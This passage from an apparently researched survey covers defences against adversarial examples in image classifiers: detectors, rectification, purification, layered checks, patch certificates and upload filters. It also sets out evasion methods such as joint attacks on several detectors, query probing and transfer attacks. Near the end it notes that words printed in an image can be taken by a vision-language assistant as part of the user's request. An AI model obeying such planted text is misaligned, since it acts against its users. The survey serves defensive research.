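None of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and attackers later evaded many of the detectors, so the most likely explanation is that the figures were too high. Classifiers have improved since 2021, which makes the smaller gaps less suspicious. A detector that passes this check may still be weak, because the check identifies only implausibly good claims.

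Vassilev and colleagues summarise the result by saying that detection is "as difficult as building a defense". This summary leaves out the halved budget and the computation required.

### What the theorem leaves open

The check assumes that a very slow classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. Tramèr argues that robustness seems limited more by data than by computation, since adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The conversion needs no extra training data, so it would be surprising if it produced a much better classifier.

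Newer theory weakens this argument somewhat. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; version from October 2026) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't show that this happens with photographs. An earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), finds that detection and correct classification are equivalent even when both sides have limited resources. For systems that generate outputs, it constructs a task where a defender can produce good answers but provably cannot detect the attacks.

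The theorem also covers only detectors that resist every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of this worst case. If a designer claims only that a detector catches FGSM images, or images from attackers who don't know about it, that claim implies nothing about robust classification. The proof does not cover adversarial patches, which change one connected area of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

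A defence may also improve by learning from the images it has to classify. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier using the whole batch of unlabelled test images and let it reject images close to its decision boundary. The classifier reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier the paper cites, which could not reject images. Under Tramèr's rule, a fairer comparison is with the 79% that a classifier had reached at 4/255, so the result is less impressive than it first appears.

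### The case for anomaly detection

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that detecting adversarial images is worth pursuing even if a classifier can label them correctly. They call this anomaly detection because it looks for images unlike legitimate ones.

Advocates of detection mainly argue that a correct label is often useless. If the attacker supplied the image, only the attacker benefits from the classifier's answer. A correct label helps when an honest user sent the image, someone altered it on the way, and the answer still reaches that user. Some altered digits are also so ambiguous that "don't know" is the best answer. A detector alerts the operator to an attack, so the operator can block the sender or ask for further proof of identity. A hospital that detects an altered scan can repeat it instead of using it to diagnose a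 patient.

This is a good argument for detection in a login system, but it does not hold for content filters. Someone who uploads a disguised explicit picture is both the attacker and the source of the image, but the operator still wants the label "explicit". The argument concerns how useful detection is, so it doesn't conflict with Tramèr's result about how difficult detection is.

Miller and colleagues also point out that a larger perturbation is more likely to fool the classifier but easier to detect. For example, JSMA leaves isolated white specks on MNIST digits, and a detector that only counts the separate white areas reaches an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. An attack succeeds only if it causes an error and escapes detection, so its success rate can peak at a medium strength. Against their own detector on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate peaked at about 13% when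 the attacker did not know about the detector and about 25% when the attacker knew everything.

Tramèr checked several detectors, including one for CIFAR-10 by Miller and colleagues, with a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. A better attack would therefore probably reduce the detector's robust accuracy below 75%.

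Miller and colleagues object to judging detectors by white-box attacks, because an attacker would normally need an insider to learn about the detector. They add that a system could choose among several detectors at random, and even an insider could not predict the choice. These measures make an attack take more work, but many of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested failed even when the attacker did not know about them.

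### False alarms when attacks are rare

Miller and colleagues concede that detection may be impractical if it produces too many false positives. How many is too many depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of incoming images that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are real is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, this gives:

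| Adversarial images | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as in the first row. In the last row, for every million images, the detector would catch 95 adversarial ones and raise 49,995 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, far below the rates in most published tests.

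Checking only the images that the system is uncertain about reduces false alarms. In the phishing-page case from Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of the 4,600 uncertain images were adversarial. A detector with the same error rates, applied only to those 4,600 images, would raise 320 alarms, 95 of them for adversarial images. But it would miss any adversarial image that the system classified confidently.

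### What to do with a flagged image

The system can reject the image, ask a person to look at it, or try to recover the correct label.

Rejection works when the sender can easily try again. A login system can ask for another photograph, so a false alarm delays a legitimate user by only a few seconds. Rejection is less suitable for a self-driving car. Miller and colleagues suggest that a car should pull over and wait for instructions after detecting an attack. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) object in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a car discarding an altered stop sign will not stop where it should, and that stopping because of an altered speed-limit sign may be dangerous too. An attacker could also halt cars just by triggering the detector.

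Human review gives better answers, but it is practical only when there are few alarms. The phishing detector's operators send uncertain images to security analysts. At the error rates above, a service that received a million images a day would need more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts to find 95 adversarial images, if each alarm took a minute to check.

#### Recovering the label by attacking again

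Morimoto and colleagues call the recovery of the correct label "rectification". Like region-based classification, their method relies on the image being just past the decision boundary. It attacks the flagged image again to bring it back:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label that the classifier now gives, which is presumably wrong.
2. Move the image in the direction that makes this label less likely.
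3. Continue until the label changes, and return the new label.

The method needs no training and no knowledge of the original image. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed images by an average L2 norm of 0.157. An FGSM version of the second attack reversed the error with changes of about 0.003.

They tested the method on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before a successful attack. It recovered at least 91% of labels for all seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Targeted attacks were harder to reverse, especially when they aimed for a class that the classifier had considered unlikely. These are the shares of correct labels recovered on CIFAR-10 with the FGSM version:

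| Original attack | Untargeted | Aimed at the second most likely class | Aimed at the fifth most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| JSMA | 99% | 99% | 77% |

Targeted FGSM moves the image a long way in a straight line. The nearest boundary may then lead to a third class, in which case the method returns another wrong label. Recovery rates for FGSM aimed at the fifth class were only 14–17% on MNIST and ImageNet.

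The method assumes that every image it receives is adversarial. If the detector flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the second attack makes the label wrong. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with detectors that measure how easily an attack can change an image's label. Accuracy on clean images was between 83% and 96%, depending on the dataset and detector, and matched the share of clean images that the detector accepted.

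This problem is serious when attacks are rare. With one adversarial image in 10,000 and the error rates above, the system would correct at most 95 labels per million images and could spoil almost 50,000. Even if the method recovered the correct label for every adversarial image it detected, it would reduce total errors only if more than 5% of images were adversarial. A system could avoid most of this damage by giving the recovered label to a human reviewer as a suggestion.

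None of the tests used an attack designed to defeat rectification. An attacker who knew about it could push the image further past the boundary, or towards a place where the nearest other class is also wrong. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested earlier defences that, like rectification, run an optimisation for each new image. They found that none was significantly more robust than a fixed classifier, and that some made the underlying classifier weaker.

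## Which strategy suits which system?

A designer can rule out some strategies before comparing robustness figures. Someone who rents a classifier as an online service cannot retrain it, and cleaning every image with a diffusion model takes too long for a system that has to answer within milliseconds. The choice among the remaining strategies depends mainly on what attackers know and how often they can try an attack.

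### What each strategy costs

The table gives examples of each strategy, with measured costs where researchers have published them.

| Defence | Access needed | Retraining | Extra delay per image | Clean accuracy lost | Strongest attacker withstood | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Parameters and training data | Yes, with about 9 times the usual computation | None for a network of the same size | 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet | White-box, on some images | No |
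| JPEG compression | None | No | Very small | 3.0 points in the web-shop test | Unaware of the defence | No |
| Diffusion purification | None | No, given a suitable diffusion model | Many runs of a large network | About 6 points on CIFAR-10 | White-box, on some images | No |
| Randomised smoothing with a denoiser | Outputs only | No, given a suitable diffusion model | Thousands of runs for a certificate | Grows with the noise | White-box, within a small L2 radius | Yes |
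| Random choice among three networks | Several classifiers | Yes, unless they already exist | Almost none | None compared with the networks' average | Sees only the scores | No |
| KoALA+ (proximity) | Hidden values | Fine-tuning | About 0.4 ms for the basic version | 8 points on CIFAR-10 | Unaware of the defence, small budgets | Only for changes in the features |
| Verifier (auxiliary model) | A copy of the classifier | Second network only | Under 0.36 ms | Up to about 5 points | White-box, for under half of PGD attacks | No |
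| Dropout uncertainty (statistical) | A network with dropout | No | 50 runs | Depends on the threshold | Unaware of the defence; others need larger changes | No |

These figures come from different tests, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation before release, but afterwards the defender runs an ordinary network. It therefore suits a service that handles many images and can accept more errors on clean ones. The most robust networks are large, though, which adds some delay.

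Diffusion purification and smoothing need no training if a suitable diffusion model already exists, but they take extra computation for every image. The undefended network in the KoALA tests took about 2 milliseconds per image. At that speed, a smoothing certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies would take about three and a half minutes, not counting the time the denoiser takes.

For a detector, the lost accuracy consists of false alarms, so it depends on the threshold.

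### DEEPSEC's side-by-side test

Testing every defence under the same conditions would be better than comparing results from separate tests. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *DEEPSEC* by putting 16 attacks and 13 defences on one platform. They found that larger perturbations are not always easier to detect, and that combining several defences raised the lower bound of protection but did not improve it overall. A combination therefore protects a designer who might have chosen a weak defence, but it is no stronger than a good one.

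However, the test was much narrower than it appeared. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, points out that the attacks targeted an undefended network, and that the platform then replayed the same images on every defended one. The results therefore apply only to transfer attacks by someone who knows nothing about the defence and cannot send it queries. Carlini also found these problems:

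- DEEPSEC scored defences by their average result over all attacks, although a real attacker would use the best one. A score of 60% means that an attacker who picked an attack at random would fail 60% of the time.
- Some attacks were too weak. FGSM fooled the MNIST network on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3, whereas Carlini's version fooled the same network on 66%.
- The version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a small network, mixed clean images into the training and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This may be why a weaker form of adversarial training came out ahead.
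- The attacks faced different sets of images. Against adversarial training, a one-step attack seemed to succeed on 39% of images and its iterative version on only 16.3%. But the 39% refers to just 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, and the 16.3% refers to all 1,000. That is about 52 successes compared with 163.

Carlini advises readers to disregard DEEPSEC's main comparisons except as evidence about transfer. The same limit applies to its finding on combined defences, because DEEPSEC did not test them against an attacker who looks for one image that defeats them all.

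### Adversarial training with a detector

A more recent combination did face such an attacker. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, from the universities of Genoa, Rome and Cagliari, proposed Multi-Shield, which adds a detector to an existing classifier. The detector uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions to measure how well an image matches a phrase. The system works in three steps:

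1. The classifier labels the image, for example as "dog".
2. CLIP compares the image with one phrase for each class, such as "Picture of a dog" and "Picture of a parrot".
3. If CLIP's best match is also "dog", the system returns that label. Otherwise it rejects the image.

The rejection score is

R(x) = max over i of h(x, P_i) − h(x, P_j)

where h is the similarity between the image and a phrase, P_i is the phrase for class i, and j is the classifier's label. Suppose "parrot" scores 0.27 and "dog" scores 0.19. If the classifier answers "dog", R is 0.08 and the system rejects the image. If it answers "parrot", R is 0 and the system accepts.

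Villani and colleagues tested the system with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their robust accuracy counts an attacked image as a success if the system labels it correctly or rejects it. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each classifier:

| Classifiers | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, with Multi-Shield | Robust accuracy, alone | With Multi-Shield, attacker unaware | With Multi-Shield, attacker informed |
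|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| Five robust, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 91.6% | 62.7% |
| Four robust, ImageNet | 73.9% | 66.2% | 21.6% | 88.5% | 27.3% |

Against an attacker who did not know about CLIP, the detector was very effective, and it hardly mattered whether the classifier was robust. Against an informed attacker, the detector added only about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. The system rejected less than 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by this attacker, so nearly all of the remaining protection came from adversarial training. CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0% when attacked directly. The gains are upper limits, because a better search might find more images that fool both networks.

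The choice of classifier made a large difference on the four smaller datasets. Under the informed attack, the system kept between 28% and 74% robust accuracy with an undefended ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 17% to 39% with a vision transformer. The CLIP versions used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also vision transformers, so one explanation is that networks of similar design are easier to fool together. Designers who add a second network for checking would do well to choose one that differs from the first.

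Villani and colleagues also tested an older detector, deep neural rejection, which looks for unusual values at several layers of the classifier. On the undefended network, its robust accuracy was 96.1% against an unaware attacker and 0% against an informed one. Multi-Shield needs less computation than that detector, but it requires meaningful class names because CLIP cannot check a label such as "Class 1".

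### When layers help, and when one attack defeats them all

Two layers offer little more protection than one if both depend on the same pixels and the attacker can compute or estimate their gradients. The attacker can then add up the losses,

L_total = L_classifier + λ₁ · L_detector 1 + λ₂ · L_detector 2

and run a single attack on the sum, with the weights λ chosen by trial and error. He and colleagues, for example, evaded three detectors at once with perturbations that were still very small. Layers of this kind help more if fooling one makes the other harder to fool, but the defender has to show this with a joint attack.

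Changing an image's pixels does not affect a layer that checks other information, such as the age of an account, the address of a web page or the number of images someone has sent that day. Suppose an image filter misses 20% of attacked images and a check of the sender's account independently stops half of those. The system then misses 10% of attacked images, and a better perturbation cannot get an image past the account check.

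*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layers, which few events reach. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer learns little from any one attempt.

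Running the fast checks first also saves computation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, timed seven detectors of fake web pages. One took 0.24 seconds per page, and a version that also searched the web took 13.36 seconds. At a million pages a day, a service would have about three fast checks running at any moment, or about 155 slow ones.

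### What attackers do in practice

Most of the attacks in the research literature use gradients or many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any real incident involved adversarial examples in this sense. They then looked at a security company's phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages. Experts had to check the pages that the detector was uncertain about.

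This is the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, with 100 cropped, masked or blurred pages among 4,600 uncertain ones. The phishing team's conference slides give a total of 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022, the vast majority of them unlike anything in the training set. The team closely studied only a small part of the rest, so the count of 100 may be incomplete.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because a successful high-confidence attack would make the detector certain of the wrong answer and the page would never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients.

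Other evidence points towards simple methods of evasion. Ji and colleagues collected 451,514 real phishing pages and reviewed 6,000 that detectors had missed. For the four detectors based on logos, between 35% and 76% of the failures involved visible differences, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. Some of these differences may not have been attempts at evasion, because they include outdated logos.

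In the other failures, the logo looked much like the real one. Some of these pages escaped detection for unrelated reasons, such as the detector looking for the logo in the wrong place or finding no login form. Ji and colleagues set such cases aside and found that most logos on the remaining pages scored below the detector's similarity threshold. They suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes on purpose, but accidental differences could also cause low scores.

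Face recognition has attracted attackers with a financial motive. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later fraud case worth $2.5 million, prosecutors said the suspect got fake driving licences accepted by wearing various wigs.

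*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real-world cases. It finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and that measures outside machine learning could largely have prevented others. Academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

The queries and work an attack requires help explain these patterns. In a 2021 phishing contest, entrants had to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so fewer queries did not mean less work.

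Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence is still valuable if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Multi-Shield's result against unaware attackers is therefore relevant to many real systems, even though a determined expert could get past the defence. But a defender who relies on attackers being unaware has to keep the design secret and watch for attackers who learn it.

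### A road-sign reader facing stickers and patches

A patch changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes, so the usual norm budgets do not describe it. Suppose a patch covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph, about 2% of the area, and changes each colour value there by half the full range. The change has an L2 norm of √3072 × 0.5, or about 28. The smoothing certificates for ImageNet described earlier cover changes with a norm of up to 0.5, and ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 does not prepare a network for such large changes either.

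The attacker faces difficulties too. A sticker on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles, in different light and through different cameras. Expectation over transformation, the averaging technique used against random defences, helps attackers design patches that survive these changes. If the car first has to locate the sign, the attack must also fool the program that searches the picture for objects. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is harder than fooling a classifier because the attack has to work in many overlapping boxes of different sizes.

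A vote over parts of the image can certify a prediction against patches. The defender trains a classifier on narrow vertical bands and applies it to every possible band. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands that are 19 pixels wide, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Changing 50 votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 100. If "stop" gets 170 votes and the next class gets 40, the lead is 130, and no patch of that width can change the answer.

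This guarantee comes with lower clean accuracy, because a narrow band often shows too little of a sign to identify it. The 224 runs also add delay. At 2 milliseconds each, they take almost half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 6 metres. Using fewer bands would be faster.

A car can check its reading of a speed-limit sign inexpensively by comparing several video frames, but an effective adversarial patch can cause the same error in most of them. A stored map of speed limits is a better second source because a patch on the sign cannot change it. The map can be out of date, so the car still needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree, such as choosing the lower limit.

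Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences for vehicles and robots on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, give understandable results and use few resources. They also warn that an error in vision can spread to planning and control, often with little human supervision. For a road-sign reader, the most practical choice is probably to train on realistic patches and check each reading against a map. Diffusion purification is too slow, and a detector that only rejects the sign leaves the car without a reading.

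### An upload filter facing repeated queries

An attacker can try to get a forbidden picture past a filter by uploading many versions and seeing which ones it accepts. Limiting uploads is an easy and useful defence. Recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With a limit of 20 uploads a day per account, 1,000 queries would take one account 50 days, or 50 accounts one day. The filter can also look for long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely upload. Hiding the filter's scores and delaying its decision slow the attacker further.

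Query limits do not stop transfer attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers evaded the email filter of the security company ProofPoint by training a copy of its model and applying what they learned from the copy to the real one. Adversarial training helps against transfer attacks, because images made for an undefended network rarely fool an adversarially trained one. The operator also has to train the filter on cropped, masked and blurred pictures, since a defence built for small perturbations may not help against these.

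Random defences suit an upload filter less well, because an attacker can keep resubmitting the same picture until it gets through. The operator can prevent this by storing the first decision and applying it to later copies, but the attacker can then change the picture slightly so that it no longer counts as a copy.

Reading the text in an image can provide a partly separate check. Ji and colleagues describe a case in which a detector that compared only the appearance of logos gave a fake Facebook logo a similarity of 0.78, below its threshold of 0.83. A related detector that also read the letters gave it 0.92 and recognised the brand. Text recognition uses the same pixels, so an informed attacker could target it too. But a phishing page still needs a name that people recognise, which limits how much the attacker can change.

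With its extra checks, the related detector flagged none of 2,500 legitimate pages, compared with 16% for the simpler one, but it also caught fewer phishing pages in a sample, 49% instead of 57%. An operator with many legitimate users may prefer the lower false positive rate and send uncertain pages to human reviewers.

### A model that reads images together with text

AI assistants that answer questions about pictures often use an image encoder to turn the picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the user's question. A perturbation that shifts these vectors can therefore change the answer even when the question stays the same. Because the answer is free text, a detector often has no fixed list of classes to compare.

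#### Adversarially tuned image encoders

A defender with access to the encoder can apply adversarial training to it and leave the language model alone:

min over θ of E_x [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

Here φ₀ is the fixed original encoder, and φ_θ is the copy being trained. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the copy's output furthest from the original's output for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Training needs no labels, so the defender can use any large collection of images. Since the copy's output stays close to the original's, the language model can usually use it without retraining.

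The method has the usual drawbacks of adversarial training. In particular, the new encoder cannot match the original exactly on clean images, so some answers get worse. Villani and colleagues name adversarial training of CLIP as future work, which makes sense because an informed attacker could easily fool their undefended CLIP model.

#### Purification

Purification needs no access to the model, so a customer who rents one can also use it. The evidence so far is discouraging for simple versions such as JPEG compression and added noise. In the web-shop test of AI agents, accuracy with either defence fell sharply once the attack took it into account. Strong compression or noise can also make small text in screenshots unreadable, so a purifier for an agent that reads screenshots has to be tested on text as well as on objects.

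#### Detectors

Multi-Shield's check can also be reversed, so that an ordinary classifier checks the answer of a model that reads text and images. This is practical when the question has a short list of possible answers, such as which product a photograph shows. For open-ended questions, the system can query the model with several altered copies of the picture and compare the answers, much as Feature Squeezing compares class probabilities. Each copy requires another answer from a large model. The system also has to compare the meaning of the answers, because two correct descriptions can use different words.

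None of these methods deals with words that the attacker writes openly in the picture, because there is no perturbation to remove. The model may read the words correctly and still treat them as part of the user's request. If the model can spend money or send messages, its operator can require a person to confirm those actions. This limits the damage from both kinds of attack, even if they go undetected.

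### The legal duty in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).
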